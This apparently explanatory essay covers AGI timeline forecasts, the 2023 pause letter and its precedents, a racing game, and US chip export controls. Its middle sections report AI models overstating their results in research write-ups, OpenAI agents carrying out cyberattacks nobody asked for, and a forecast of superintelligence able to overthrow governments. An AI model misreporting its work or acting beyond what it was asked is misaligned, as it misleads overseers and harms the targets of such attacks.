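The dates moved later during 2025, after the corrections to the model and a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In 2026 they moved earlier, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes mainly to new time horizon data. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced the horizon needed to automate programming from three years to one. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a planner who relied on the January dates would have had a year and a half less time under the April ones.

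In August the group added a method that doesn't use a required time horizon. It estimates how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, and assumes that the excess over one grows exponentially until the speed-up reaches about 20 times. Kokotajlo thinks a company at that point would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. His median estimates were a twofold speed-up, with the excess doubling every five months. The table shows how the date changes with different inputs, counting from August 2026.

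| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Months to a 20-fold speed-up | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The two lowest speed-ups come from a METR study, and METR thinks they are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well exaggerate. These estimates put the date anywhere from September 2027 to April 2030. Much of the disagreement about the future is therefore about how useful AI already is. One reader raised the more basic objection that evidence that AI makes human programmers faster doesn't show that it could work without them.

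The August forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company slows development, a late arrival will not be evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

### Predictions that came too early

Well-known people in the field have also predicted AI milestones that did not arrive on time. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months.

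AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three as misses. Hinton's advice was clearly wrong. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still had too few. But Hinton's prediction was about skill, and the site graded it on employment. In 2020 a team at Google reported that its program had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. If "do better" means reading one type of scan, Hinton was arguably right, though radiologists do far more than that.

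Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends even more on its wording. If "the code" means all code that anyone writes, AI was writing far less than 90% of it by September 2025. That October, Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers, but a listener in March could not have known that this would count as fulfilling it.

Musk's prediction is hard to defend, because any reasonable test of being smarter than every human would include work that models still did badly at the end of 2025. But a month after the first statement, Musk said such AI would probably come "next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026.

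Generous wording can also make a doubtful forecast count as a success. Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, the only correct one was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site credits it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate was better, but he had not predicted that AI would win gold.

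The remedy is to agree on a test in advance. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable prediction and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true, while crediting the company for making a prediction at all. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It found that only one of the essay's eight major predictions was clearly wrong by mid-2026, though four were still open or too early to grade.

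Todd suggests that, over the 18 months to October 2026, it would have worked well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. By that measure the leaders were too optimistic, but their error was much smaller than that of the surveyed researchers, who were too pessimistic about mathematics. Todd's correction would not have fixed Hinton's prediction about radiologists, who were still in demand nine years later.

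### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known skeptics of short timelines. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

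The main reason was mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. A company mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models, and it can find out by running an experiment. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers had its main ingredients before Google published it in 2017, and a friend of Patel's at an AI company thinks someone could have combined them two years earlier. A system that could draw on the whole literature and work without rest might find many such combinations.

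Patel also cites evidence from the companies. Spending on coding agents by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures spending, not results, and the Anthropic figure depends on what the company means by "leads". METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is stronger evidence, but a doubling is far from full automation.

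### Epoch AI's test of automated research

A month before Patel's essay, Epoch AI tested whether models could make a machine learning discovery by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Models that had never seen the paper on this method had to find a new method that improved training as much, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

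OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious problem when nobody checks a researcher's work. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to make discoveries.

Models did much better in an August 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect. They had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agents, including Fable 5, closed much of that gap without internet access. However, none found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best all resembled published ones.

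The two results are compatible, since models could improve a known measure by combining known ideas but could not reproduce the gain from a new idea. Epoch AI's result is only a minor obstacle if most progress in AI comes from combining known ideas, as Patel believes, but people will remain essential for longer if progress depends on occasional new methods. The test used only one human discovery, and a model might do much better or worse on another.

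### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the feedback loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the automation of all work much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed a different milestone, whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%, a smaller gap than their reputations suggest.

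Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens when AI improves its own algorithms while computing power stays fixed. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to speed up the next ones enough for progress to accelerate, probably by a lot. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this would continue for many rounds before the easy gains ran out.

A small difference in the strength of the loop has a large effect on the pace of progress. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 27 months. If each takes 20% longer, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, ten doublings take 13 years. Both paths start with the same six months, so the early speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic cannot yet show which path the industry is on.

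The view of Christiano, who has long worked on AI safety, is closer to Kokotajlo's. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Some of these views can soon be tested. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true and Kokotajlo's does not, the case for 2040 will be somewhat stronger. But Kokotajlo gave full automation in 2027 little more than an even chance, so it could easily come a year later.

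## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and its precedents

Most forecasts of AGI assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The best-known early attempt to slow it came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies.

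The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety rules to ensure that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models.

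The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had advised on the text. The Decoder also lists the cofounder of the image-generation company Stability AI and three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI did not sign. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute could check them.

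### What the companies did next

At an event at MIT in April, Altman said that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). For at least part of the six months, then, OpenAI may have been doing what the institute asked without having agreed to it. But it kept adding features to GPT-4, including plugins that let the model act on a user's behalf. Altman thought this work raised safety issues that the letter had left out.

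When Google (2023) released PaLM 2 in May, it said that it was still training the model's successor, Gemini. In December, Google reported that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so Gemini's training was probably the kind that the institute wanted to stop. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in July, but neither was more powerful than GPT-4.

According to Fortune (2023), Musk incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, in March, the month of the letter, and reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it. When the six months ended, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organizers had failed to secure a pause but might be winning a longer fight over public opinion.

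Politicians had become more interested. The Senate had held hearings, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain was preparing an international summit. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that "no new laws have passed".

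Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. In Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he says his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. The letter did fairly well by that standard, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already drawing attention to AI, and nobody can say how much of the debate would have happened without it.

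### Why nobody paused

Nobody could have enforced the pause. The Future of Life Institute asked for it to be verifiable but did not explain how. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published days later, suggested limiting the computing power used in a training run, a rough measure of how capable the model would be. But no American agency had the authority to set such a limit or a way to detect who had exceeded it. A company that stopped would have had to trust its competitors' assurances that they had stopped too.

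Companies also had no agreed use for the time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic now favors slowing AI down but still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". Amodei (2026) asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "What would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei thinks that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

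The letter's supporters thought companies would benefit from practice at coordinating. The institute argued that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the pressure to compete and encourage them to cooperate. Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, expected the pause to have very little effect on progress, because companies could keep collecting data and improving their methods, then train a better model six months later. He saw its value in building "good habits" and showing that competitors could coordinate at all. On this view, anyone who wants companies to coordinate later should start while it still seems too early.

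Amodei's objection is strong when applied to safety research, but the institute also wanted auditors, regulators and a way to track large amounts of computing power. These take years to build, and the work can start without a dangerous model. But the institute admitted that they would take longer than six months, so the pause would have ended with most of that work unfinished. If nothing had gone wrong during the pause, companies might also have been less willing to agree to another.

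Rivalry made a pause harder. The institute believed that the companies would like to pause but felt they could not. The Conversation relays a report that a senior Microsoft executive described "very, very high" pressure from Satya Nadella to get GPT-4 and other new models to the public quickly. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and had little reason to stop just after OpenAI had released the best model in the world.

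Many people did not believe in the danger. Some critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. But disbelief cannot fully explain company leaders' decisions. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Altman and many other leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They accepted that some future AI could be extremely dangerous, but apparently did not think the next model would be. Mowshowitz also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but supported the pause anyway.

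The institute's letter also combined several concerns, from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilization. This probably attracted more signatures but made it harder to say what would count as a solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

### Racing as a two-player game

People often argue that a pause is hopeless because anyone who stops will lose to someone who doesn't. Grace (2022) tested this argument with a simple game in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three months before the letter. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI or wait. A player who builds gives up one unit. If only one player builds, and the AI is safe, the builder takes ten units from the other. If the AI destroys everything, both lose ten.

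Let p be the chance of destruction if anyone builds. A player who builds alone can expect

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player who waits while the other builds loses ten units either way.

| You | Rival | Your payoff | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
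| Build | Wait | 9 − 20p | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| Wait | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Build | −1 − 10p | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

When the danger is 10%, building is better whatever the rival does, although both players would be better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual restraint is unstable because either player gains by breaking it. When the danger is 50%, each player does best by copying the rival, so mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger exceeds 45%, and above 90% waiting is best even against a rival who builds.

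In a stag hunt, each player's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If the danger is 50%, waiting is the better bet only if you think your rival is more than 80% likely to wait too. If the danger is 70%, a 29% chance that your rival will wait is enough. Trust is harder to maintain with more players. If five rivals are each 95% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all five will wait is only 77%.

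Verification can make restraint stable even when the danger is low. Suppose the danger is 10% and inspectors have some chance v of catching a secret project early enough for the other player to start building too. A player who cheats then expects a payoff of 7(1 − v) − 2v, or 7 − 9v, which is below zero once v exceeds 78%. Inspectors who found the project only after it was finished would not change the payoffs.

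A changed belief about the danger can also make restraint stable, but only if both players change their minds. If one thinks p is zero, it will build. The other, who thinks p is 50%, will expect this and build too, because −6 is better than −10. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that a player who sees no danger may not want everyone to slow down, since that would delay the benefits of AI. The institute faced roughly this situation in 2023, when few of the people running AI companies thought the next model had anything like a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe.

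Grace acknowledges that the payoffs are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If extinction means a loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, mutual restraint is stable whenever the danger exceeds about 0.9%. A player still has reason to race against a rival who is already building, because in Grace's game a second project adds no danger. If two projects each had an independent 50% chance of destroying everything, the combined chance would be 75%, and a player facing the 1,000-unit loss would do better to wait even if the rival built.

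Carlsmith describes how even a cautious country could decide to race. In this example, the country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It should race if it is sure that its rival will, and hold back if it is sure that its rival won't. A government that assumes its rival will race can therefore help cause the race it fears.

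### Technologies that people held back

A broader objection to a pause is that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. Grace replies that people often do. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a ban, people can be slow to develop something valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

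The institute's favorite precedent was the pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 replaced it with safety rules matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them within a few years as the risks came to look smaller.

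The pause had few drawbacks beyond some delayed experiments. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants that they could lose. Even so, the system relied on people to disclose violations. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified, and the public learned of it from a report in the journal *Science* rather than from an inspection. The pause was about as long as the one the institute proposed in 2023, but researchers in the field had called for it themselves, they knew what they would do with the time, and the biotechnology industry barely existed.

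Restrictions on human cloning have lasted much longer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries then banned cloning people. About three decades later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child, though laboratories in several countries have cloned other primates or human embryos. But cloning people is dangerous and few parents want it, so countries have given up almost nothing by banning it.

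Germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is a harder test. It could prevent some inherited diseases, and the CRISPR technique has put it within reach of many laboratories with access to a fertility clinic. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The punishment probably deterred others, but the authorities had not caught him in time to prevent the births. Grace finds it notable that very different countries adopted similar restrictions without an explicit agreement, even though genetic enhancement might give a country an advantage. But that advantage would take a generation to appear, while a more capable AI model can make money within weeks.

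Nuclear power is the closest of these precedents to AI in economic value. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and the first of those approved in 2012 did not enter commercial service until 2023. Only large utilities and a handful of manufacturers could build reactors, and nobody could have hidden one. With fewer reactors, power companies burned more coal and gas, and the resulting air pollution killed people. Regulation was only one cause of the slowdown. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. France, South Korea and China kept building reactors while the American industry slowed.

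These cases show that people sometimes hold back valuable technologies, but AI differs from those technologies in two important ways. It brings in far more money than recombinant DNA did in 1974 or human cloning ever has. It is also easier to copy, since anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can duplicate them at almost no cost.

Copying is less of a problem for a pause on new models, because training one still takes a large data center full of specialized chips. Tegmark told Albergotti that these sites use so much power that satellites can detect them, and that very few companies can make the chips. A government could therefore find much of the hardware, somewhat as it can find a reactor.

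Research on better algorithms is much harder to see. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader pauses, a secret project with a fraction f of the leader's computing power catches up after

T = 8 × log2(1 / f) months

A project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months, and one with 1% would need about 53. The halving time is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the first project might need between 17 and 47 months. Progress might also slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

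The Soviet biological weapons program shows how long a government can hide research. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its work on them. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a large coalition of countries could restrict computing power well enough to hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. A ban lasting decades would be much harder, because each improvement in algorithms would let smaller, less visible projects reach the same capabilities.

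### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a narrower target but a much broader restriction. The Statement on Superintelligence applies only to AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, rather than to every model more powerful than a current one. But it calls for a prohibition with no end date, which governments would keep in place until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the project has "strong public buy-in".

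Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the conservative strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. In its newsletter on the launch, the Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The count later passed 134,000, more than four times that of the 2023 letter.

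Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*). Whether it amounts to a ban depends on whether anyone can meet its conditions. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, who would measure public support or who would enforce the prohibition.

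Carlsmith's essay suggests a different problem with waiting for consensus, because a pandemic or nuclear war could strike in the meantime and safe superintelligence might help to prevent one. Carlsmith puts the chance of such an existential catastrophe at very roughly 0.1% a year. On that estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. A year that cut the danger from 20% to 18% would be worthwhile, but one that cut it from 2% to 1.95% would not, even if many scientists still had doubts. To apply this rule, however, a government would need reliable estimates of small changes in risk, which nobody has.

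In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans polled thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show that, because some of the other 95% may have wanted modest rules or had no opinion.

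By December 2026 no government had enacted the prohibition. Amodei did call for slower progress in September of that year, but he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The letter and the statement may still have made it easier for a chief executive to say such things in public.

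## United States export controls on AI chips

Unlike the organizers of the 2023 letter, who had no way to enforce a pause, the US government had a way to slow down companies in other countries. In October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened, loosened and rewritten the rules since. The government wanted to hold back a rival's military and economy, and had no particular date for AGI in mind.

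### Why governments control chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of the three to control, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute can be controlled. Large training runs need huge data centers, which are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips. Officials can count chips and measure their performance, so a law can use compute to define which models it covers, and a company can ration compute between projects. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

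Export controls mostly rely on the simplest method, refusing to deliver chips, but Sastry and colleagues also describe more ambitious controls. Governments could keep an international register of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or limit the connections between chips so that nobody can combine them into a huge cluster. Chips could also be built to require several parties' consent before a large run. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one use of such controls. They disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable, and some of the ideas still need basic research.

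A government can intervene at several points between a chip's design and its use.

| Stage | Main companies | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | Ban sales of chips above a performance limit |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Refuse export licenses for the machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Make the factory check who its customers are |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Restrict memory sales |
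| Server assembly | Dell, Super Micro, Gigabyte | License shipments and trace resales |
| Data centers | Cloud companies | Restrict who may rent the chips |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. The United States can restrict chips made abroad because its foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. The United States has also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of some chipmaking machines.

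Export controls on chipmaking machines take years to reduce the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build and a major upgrade about two. Controls on finished chips take effect immediately, but the chips are small, valuable and easy to resell.

### The rules and the redesigned chips

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they processed data and how fast they exchanged it with other chips. Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which processed data as fast as the originals but were legal because their connections were slower.

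In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832, over three times the new limit of 4,800. The H800 had the same TPP, so it was now banned too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was well under the limit.

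| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. That makes it poor for the first stage of training, which is mostly arithmetic, but good for running a finished model, when the chip often has to wait for data from memory. The distinction between training and running a model became less useful as companies did more reinforcement learning, because models spend much of that training generating answers.

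More than a year after the October 2023 ban, Chinese companies were still producing competitive models with chips they had bought legally in the year between the two rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The government then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The administration had blocked sales of the H20 in April, but agreed that summer to allow them again in exchange for 15% of the revenue. After a summit with Xi Jinping later in 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

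The United States began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country. But the Chinese government also limited imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. By comparison, xAI's cluster for training Grok 3 used more than 100,000 H100s, which have the same processing performance as H200s.

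### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, then issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, three days after the bureau filed it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centers that operate as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,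 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold still allows enough computing power to train a large model. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a chip of this class does useful work at 30% of its peak speed. At that rate, 760 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in two months, which is the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek-V3's training. Unless the bureau lowers the allowance, it will be enough to train more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

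The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American companies operating there. A week later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries (Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026)). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

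Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s to China. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips there in the previous quarter but had no plans to ship more, and she gave no reason. Between them, Nvidia and the two governments had closed most of the legal routes within about two weeks.

Export controls can move quickly because an agency can issue them without new legislation. Europe's duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect 32 months after ChatGPT came out. But an agency can also withdraw a rule quickly, and a policy that changes every few months is an unreliable way to delay AI for long. Companies that expect a reversal can store chips, sign contracts for later delivery or rent them abroad while they wait.

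### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023 that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected its premises with Singaporean police. Five months later, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*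 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found the shipments in Malaysian trade records.

Nvidia's explanations are hard to reconcile. It now says its ban on Megaspeed has been in force since June 2025. But in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Nvidia also told officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners, but Bloomberg calculated that the figure was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators to check on the hardware, but two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's equipment.

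In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes the evidence, which came from loan documents. One Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan and listed the rack's serial number. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it. A second company had listed a server with Blackwell chips and 32 servers with H200s at the same site.

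How the rack got to Shanghai is unclear, and the company that pledged it as collateral says it had only ordinary commercial dealings with Megaspeed. The loan documents prove that some Blackwell chips reached China, but not that the Malaysian shipment did. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, while that shipment would fill more than 240 racks. Reporters found the rack only because its owner needed a loan, which shows how weak the tracking was.

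Other cases suggest that smuggling was widespread. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some of the buyers were universities under American sanctions. The two departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the largest, prosecutors accused three men, including a cofounder of Super Micro, in March 2026 of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The cofounder pleaded not guilty, and one of the others later signed a plea agreement.

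The known smuggling is small next to legal sales. The Malaysian records imply a price of about $45,000 per chip, so $2.5 billion would buy around 55,000 chips. Even if each were three times as powerful as an H200, together they would provide less than a third of the computing power that was sitting in Hong Kong. These figures cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have detected, so the true total may be much higher. Still, Beijing's import limits may have kept more computing power out of China in 2026 than the known smugglers brought in.

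### How much a shortage of compute delays progress

Nobody has measured how long the controls have delayed Chinese AI, but a model published in November 2025 can be used to estimate the delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) predicts how METR's time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly. The paper considers an AI company running short of money, but the reasoning also applies to one that cannot buy chips.

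In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms. Because researchers need compute for their experiments, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. This gives

growth rate of horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here k is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when compute for experiments rises by 1%. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. A company whose compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling has half the growth rate, which is different from having half as many chips.

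Going from a two-hour time horizon to 32 hours takes four doublings. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, that takes 28 months. If compute grows at half the rate, each doubling takes 14 months and the same progress takes 56 months.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. On this path, models reach a 50% chance of completing one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% chance seven years later than they otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

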